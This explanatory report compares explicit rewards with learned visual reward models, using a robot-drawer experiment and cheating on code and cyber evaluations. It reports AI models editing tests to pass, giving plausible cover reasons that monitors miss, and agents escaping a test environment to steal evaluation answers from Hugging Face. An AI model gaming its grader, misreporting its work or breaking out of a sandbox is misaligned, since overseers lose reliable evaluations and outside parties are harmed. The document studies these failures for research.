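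The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found less variation among five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks. Rates of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). AISI thinks cheating depends largely on training techniques, including alignment training, and not just on the model's capability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its rates as lower bounds because the language model that looked for cheating may have missed some.

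### Finding and patching the gap

Defenders of explicit rewards can reply that engineers can find and patch gaps in a program. The rulebook experiment supports this. The recall-only check differs from the exact reward only in lacking a precision term, and adding that term raised the final score from 0.692 to 0.838 or more. A neural network's judgement is hard to repair in such a targeted way.

Engineers may also be able to find the gap before training. Arunkumar and colleagues scored sample explanations with each flawed check and counted how often a worse explanation outscored a better one, which requires no trained model. This worked because they already had the exact reward. Without it, engineers need people or another model to judge the samples, and models still miss a lot. Claude models that Zhong and colleagues asked to spot cheating caught 86% to 89% of cases on the short problems,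 but only 42% to 65% on the repair tasks. In some of the missed cases, the cheating model had given a plausible technical reason for its change.

Attempts to stop models from cheating on code tests have had mixed results. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them to pass, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1. Models could still write code tailored to particular tests. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost zero, but models also solved fewer of the original tasks.

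A patch also comes too late for a model that has already learned to do whatever its grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues warn that further training may teach the model only what the grader now rewards, without changing this tendency. Developers may have to retrain a version from before the flawed training, using the repaired check.

The gap may lie outside the check. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Checking the answers more thoroughly would not have stopped them, because stolen answers can be correct.

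## A robot that opens the wrong drawer: a learned reward against a completion signal

The checkers for code and mathematics score text, which a program can read exactly. To score a robot that opens a drawer, a program needs the distance the drawer has moved. A simulator stores that distance, but a real robot usually has only camera images. Researchers have therefore built general-purpose visual reward models, which take a video of a robot and a written instruction and return a score. They hope these models will also work for new tasks and new robots.

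Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared two of these models with an explicit reward in *CRITICHACK*. They trained the same simulated robot arm on either a visual model's scores or the simulator's measure of task completion, with the same starting policy, training method and amount of practice.

### One cabinet, two kinds of reward

The robot has to open the middle drawer of a three-drawer cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. A run is a success if the middle drawer ends at least 54 millimetres open. It is a wrong-drawer failure if the robot misses that target and opens the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further. Every remaining run is an "other failure", and in most of these the robot makes little progress. The researchers sorted the runs using the simulator's record of the drawers, which the visual models don't have access to.

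The completion signal is how far the middle drawer is open at the end, divided by 54 millimetres and capped at 1. If the drawer ends 27 millimetres open, the signal is 0.5.

One of the learned rewards was Robometer, which Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built from a vision-language model (a neural network that takes in images and text) with 4 billion parameters. They trained it on more than a million recordings, covering 21 kinds of robot and including many failures. It estimates how far a task has progressed and whether the task is complete, and it can pick the better of two recordings. In the drawer experiment, the reward was its estimate of the probability of success, based on eight frames from the run.

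The other, RoboReward-8B from *ROBOREWARD* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), scores a whole run from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Most public robot recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues created examples of failure by pairing some videos with instructions the robot had not carried out and cutting others short.

The starting policy had learned from demonstrations. In 512 test runs, it opened the right drawer 17.2% of the time and the wrong one 14.1% of the time. It then practiced for 5,040 episodes in each training run. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

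| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-drawer failure | Upper drawer opened, whatever the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 (6.8 to 13.6) | +10.9 (7.3 to 14.5) | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 (1.2 to 10.6) | +11.6 (8.0 to 15.4) | +14.7 |
| Completion signal | 5 | +13.9 (9.5 to 18.3) | +1.6 (−2.0 to 5.2) | +5.0 |

After training on Robometer, the robot opened the wrong drawer in 25% of attempts, almost as often as the right one. Its success rate also rose from 17% to 27%, so a developer who tracked only that number would have missed the problem. Wrong-drawer failures rose by at least 9.2 points in every Robometer training run and by at most 4.1 points in any training run that used the completion signal. With three more training runs for each reward, the average difference between the two rewards was 8.3 points (5.0 to 11.6).

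The effect also appeared with a different cabinet layout and a starting policy that had already trained on both visual models. In that setup, the wrong-drawer failure rate was 5.3 points higher with Robometer than with a completion signal. Luo and colleagues compared each test run before and after Robometer training and found that 302 "other failures" had become successes and 189 had become wrong-drawer failures.

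The completion signal had an advantage in this comparison because it used exact measurements and the same 54-millimetre threshold as the definition of success. The shared threshold made it correct by construction, like the hand-written rewards in earlier benchmarks. But a robot that opened both drawers still earned full reward, and the share of runs in which the upper drawer opened rose by 5.0 points (0.6 to 9.6). Alice's reward left out lava in much the same way, although leaving out the upper drawer did far less damage than the visual models' mistake.

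### The trained policies on a physical arm

The researchers tested the starting policy, three of the Robometer policies and three of the completion policies on a real Franka arm and a cabinet built to match the simulated one, with 120 trials for each of the three groups. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% with the starting policy to 24.2% with the Robometer policies and 10.0% with the completion policies. The gap between the two trained groups was 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 4.2 to 25.0. Success rose from 10.8% with the starting policy to 17.5% with the Robometer policies and 20.0% with the completion policies.

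The real robot ran policies trained entirely in simulation. The trials show that a habit learned from a flawed reward can persist on hardware, but they don't test how well either reward would train a physical robot.

Luo and colleagues later checked Robometer on real images by using it to score the videos of the starting policy's 120 trials. Its average score was 0.59 for the ten wrong-drawer failures, 0.34 for the 13 successes and 0.10 overall. There are too few videos to be sure that Robometer scores the wrong drawer higher than the right one, but it clearly scores the wrong drawer far above average, as it did in simulation.

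### Why a failure can grow along with success

The formula for a KL penalty on a language model also explains the robot's behaviour. With a penalty of strength λ, the best policy reweights each run by exp(r/λ), where r is its reward. Grouping the runs by outcome c gives

new share of c = old share of c × E[exp(r/λ) | c] / E[exp(r/λ)],

where the top average covers only runs with outcome c and the bottom one covers all runs. If λ is large, so that the policy changes only slightly, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is higher than the average over all runs. A failure does not need to outscore success to grow. It only needs to outscore the runs it replaces.

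Robometer's scores for the starting policy averaged 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures. The average over all runs was 0.32, so the other failures must have averaged about 0.18. Suppose each run receives the average score for its outcome and λ is 0.5.

| Outcome | Share before | Score | exp(score/0.5) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 3.597 | 29% |
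| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 3.387 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.433 | 48% |

Opening either drawer becomes more common because the learned reward scores both outcomes far above runs in which the robot achieves little. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for any failure, the share of wrong-drawer failures would instead fall to 7%.

Luo and colleagues treat the formula as an approximation because it only reweights what the starting policy already did, while real training also produces new behaviour. Applied to the individual scores of the 512 test runs, it predicted that Robometer would raise success by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. Averaged over eight training runs, success actually rose by 10.0 points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.2.

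Stronger optimisation increasingly favours the highest-scoring runs, so its effect depends on whether those runs are successes or failures. In a separate experiment, training could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise, which a frozen network turned into movements. In one run of this experiment, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64, while successes fell from 12 to 4, a familiar pattern of overoptimisation. The robot in the main experiment had not reached that stage, so success was still rising.

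### How a good accuracy score hid the fault

Developers often test a reward model by taking a random success and a random failure and asking how often the success scores higher. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. On the starting policy's runs, Robometer achieved 0.850, which looks good. Against wrong-drawer failures alone it achieved 0.539, barely better than guessing, and against other failures it achieved 0.914. There were 72 wrong-drawer failures and 352 other failures, so the overall figure is

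(72 × 0.539 + 352 × 0.914) / 424 = 0.850.

The easy cases outnumber the difficult ones by almost five to one, so they largely determine the average. But training makes the difficult cases more common.

To test whether Robometer's scores depend on which drawer the instruction names, the researchers rescored the same videos with different instructions. When the instruction asked for a cup instead of a drawer, every average fell below 0.02, so the scores do depend on the kind of task. But when the instruction named the top drawer, the average for runs that had opened the middle drawer rose from 0.679 to 0.747, while the average for runs that had opened the top drawer, now the correct one, stayed at about 0.6. RoboReward-8B also failed this test.

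Liang and colleagues had already seen RoboReward give the highest score to a robot that picked up the wrong object, and their tests suggested that Robometer was more reliable. They had trained Robometer to give no credit for videos of a different task. But videos of different tasks often differ in many ways, so a model can learn to tell them apart without learning what "middle" means. Luo and colleagues recommend adding recordings in which a robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

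These results also qualify Lee and colleagues' more encouraging finding that, in three simulated tasks, a reward model's accuracy on unused recordings correlated (0.83) with the success of the policies trained on it.

### Predicting which cube the robot will stack

If the explanation is right, the damage should be predictable before training. Luo and colleagues tried to predict it on a second simulated task, in which the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube of a similar red stood nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy usually meant not stacking the right cube. Robometer gave higher scores when the stacked cube came from one of the two positions, regardless of which cube it was.

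The researchers predicted that training on Robometer would increase wrong stacks only if the decoy stood in the favoured position. With the decoy there, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of runs. When they swapped the cubes, wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. In a third arrangement, training mixed the similar decoy with a blue one, which Robometer distinguished more easily from the target. The researchers predicted no increase, and wrong stacks again fell from 18% to zero. Training on the simulator's record of whether the robot had stacked the correct cube eliminated wrong stacks in all three arrangements.

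This gives developers a test they can run before training. They let the starting policy act a few hundred times, label the outcomes and check whether any failure scores higher than the runs it could replace. The test's predictions were correct in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it, and they made seven of those predictions before training.

Predicting whether a failure will become more common requires knowing which runs it can replace. With the cubes swapped, wrong stacks averaged a score of 0.52, compared with 0.34 for all runs, so the rule used for the drawers would have predicted more wrong stacks. The correct comparison was with stacks of the right cube, which averaged 0.73. The researchers knew to make that comparison only because they had studied how the starting policy chose its cubes.

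### Putting the other drawers back

Wrong-drawer failures get their score from the drawer's movement, so Luo and colleagues removed that movement from the images. After each simulated run, they returned every object not named in the instruction to its original position, left the robot and the named object as they were, and rendered the frames again. On the new frames, Robometer's average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27.

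Over three training runs, this repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, almost the same changes as with the completion signal. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had done the most harm, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained on the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. Rendering the frames again without resetting the objects did not help, which confirms that the improvement came from the reset.

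A simpler rule cancelled the reward whenever another object moved by more than a millimetre. Training on this rule cut successes on the drawers from 88 to 25 out of 512. Discouraging the robot from disturbing other objects was reasonable, but the threshold was too strict. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer by at least a millimetre.

The repair combines a learned reward with exact knowledge of the simulated world, and someone has to specify which objects the instruction names. It therefore needs almost everything a completion signal needs, but engineers do not have to write a new formula for success in every task.

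A learned reward can also avoid the fault without any re-rendering. With the second cabinet layout, the researchers trained policies using a reward from a small classifier, which they had fitted to 384 runs of the drawer task that the simulator had labelled as successes or failures. Some of those runs came from policies trained on visual rewards, so the classifier's training data included the mistakes that such rewards encourage. Over six training runs, success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-drawer failures did not increase. But the classifier covers only one task, and its labels came from an explicit rule.

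### When nothing measures the drawer

Outside a simulator, engineers could attach a sensor to one drawer, but a robot with many jobs would need a different measurement for each. Instead, a person usually watches every attempt and records success or failure using a clear criterion. This takes many hours of work.

Two studies compared such labels with general visual models while training real robots. Lee and colleagues used RoboReward-8B on two tasks new to the model. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Robometer on four tasks with a two-armed robot. Each figure in the table is a success rate in percent, from 20 trials for Lee and colleagues and 30 for *RARM*. The robots and training methods differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

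| Task | Study | Before training | Person's labels | Visual model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Lee and colleagues | 5 | 75 | 50 |
| Open a drawer | Lee and colleagues | 10 | 90 | 80 |
| Open a drawer | Yang and colleagues | 33 | 77 | 67 |
| Take an eraser out of a box | Yang and colleagues | 17 | 67 | 67 |
| Pass a container between arms | Yang and colleagues | 7 | 47 | 17 |
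| Fold a shirt | Yang and colleagues | 7 | 23 | 30 |

The visual models improved on the starting policy in every row, without further fitting to the task. They did worse than a person's labels on four tasks, about as well on one, and slightly better on the shirt task. With so few trials, the small differences could be due to chance.

In shirt folding, a reward for complete success alone is correct but sparse. The robot almost never completes all three stages by accident, so it has little to learn from. Yang and colleagues' learned reward, RARM, compares short clips of the robot with a recording of one successful attempt. It gives a reward only when a clip closely matches a part of the recording later than any matched before. With RARM, the robot folded the shirt in 83% of trials, and it also did better than with a person's labels on the other three tasks. However, RARM needs a recording of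 every new task, and an operator still marked each attempt as a success or failure when it ended.

Liang and colleagues found a similar advantage in simulation. On two new tasks, the robot learned two to four times faster with a version of Robometer trained on related tasks than with a reward for success alone. With the success-only reward, it still eventually reached a success rate close to 100%.

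### Unfamiliar tasks and robots

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) make the closest comparison with a hand-written reward on unfamiliar tasks. They trained policies on simulated tasks that their visual models had not seen, and changed only the reward. The starting policy succeeded 55.6% of the time. Training on the simulator's own reward, which uses exact state, raised this to 60.7%. Their best visual reward raised it to 58.9% and Robometer to 57.4%, while RoboReward-8B lowered it to 53.4%.

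The order is what we would expect if exact state helps, but the evidence is weak. Wu and colleagues trained only one policy on each reward, and results for the same policy varied by one to three points between tests. Even the simulator's reward added only five points, so differences among the other rewards are hard to detect.

A visual model's accuracy also varies between robots and rooms, so a good average may not hold in a new laboratory. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on recordings of 14 kinds of robot. RoboReward-8B was the most accurate, with an average error of 0.67 points on a five-point scale, but its error was 1.39 on one set of recordings of a two-armed robot. GPT-5's errors ranged from 0.28 to 1.37 across the sets.

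On a real arm, Liang and colleagues raised success from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. RoboReward had given high scores for the wrong object, which reinforced that mistake. In a longer, two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward did not improve it.

Visual scores can help even when they are applied only after the robot's attempts have been recorded. Wu and colleagues recorded 60 attempts at each of four tasks on two real robots, used their visual model to pick out the promising ones, and trained the robots to copy those. Success rose on all four tasks, including from 47% to 62% for opening a drawer. When the same vision-language model did the scoring without their extra training, success at opening the drawer fell to 18%. Neither study included a hand-written reward in its tests on real robots.

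Liang and colleagues point out that a camera cannot directly show contact forces or how secure a grip is, so a visual model may miss a failing grasp until the object slips. In a simulator, an explicit reward can include quantities like these, as the four-legged robot's reward did with its torque penalty.
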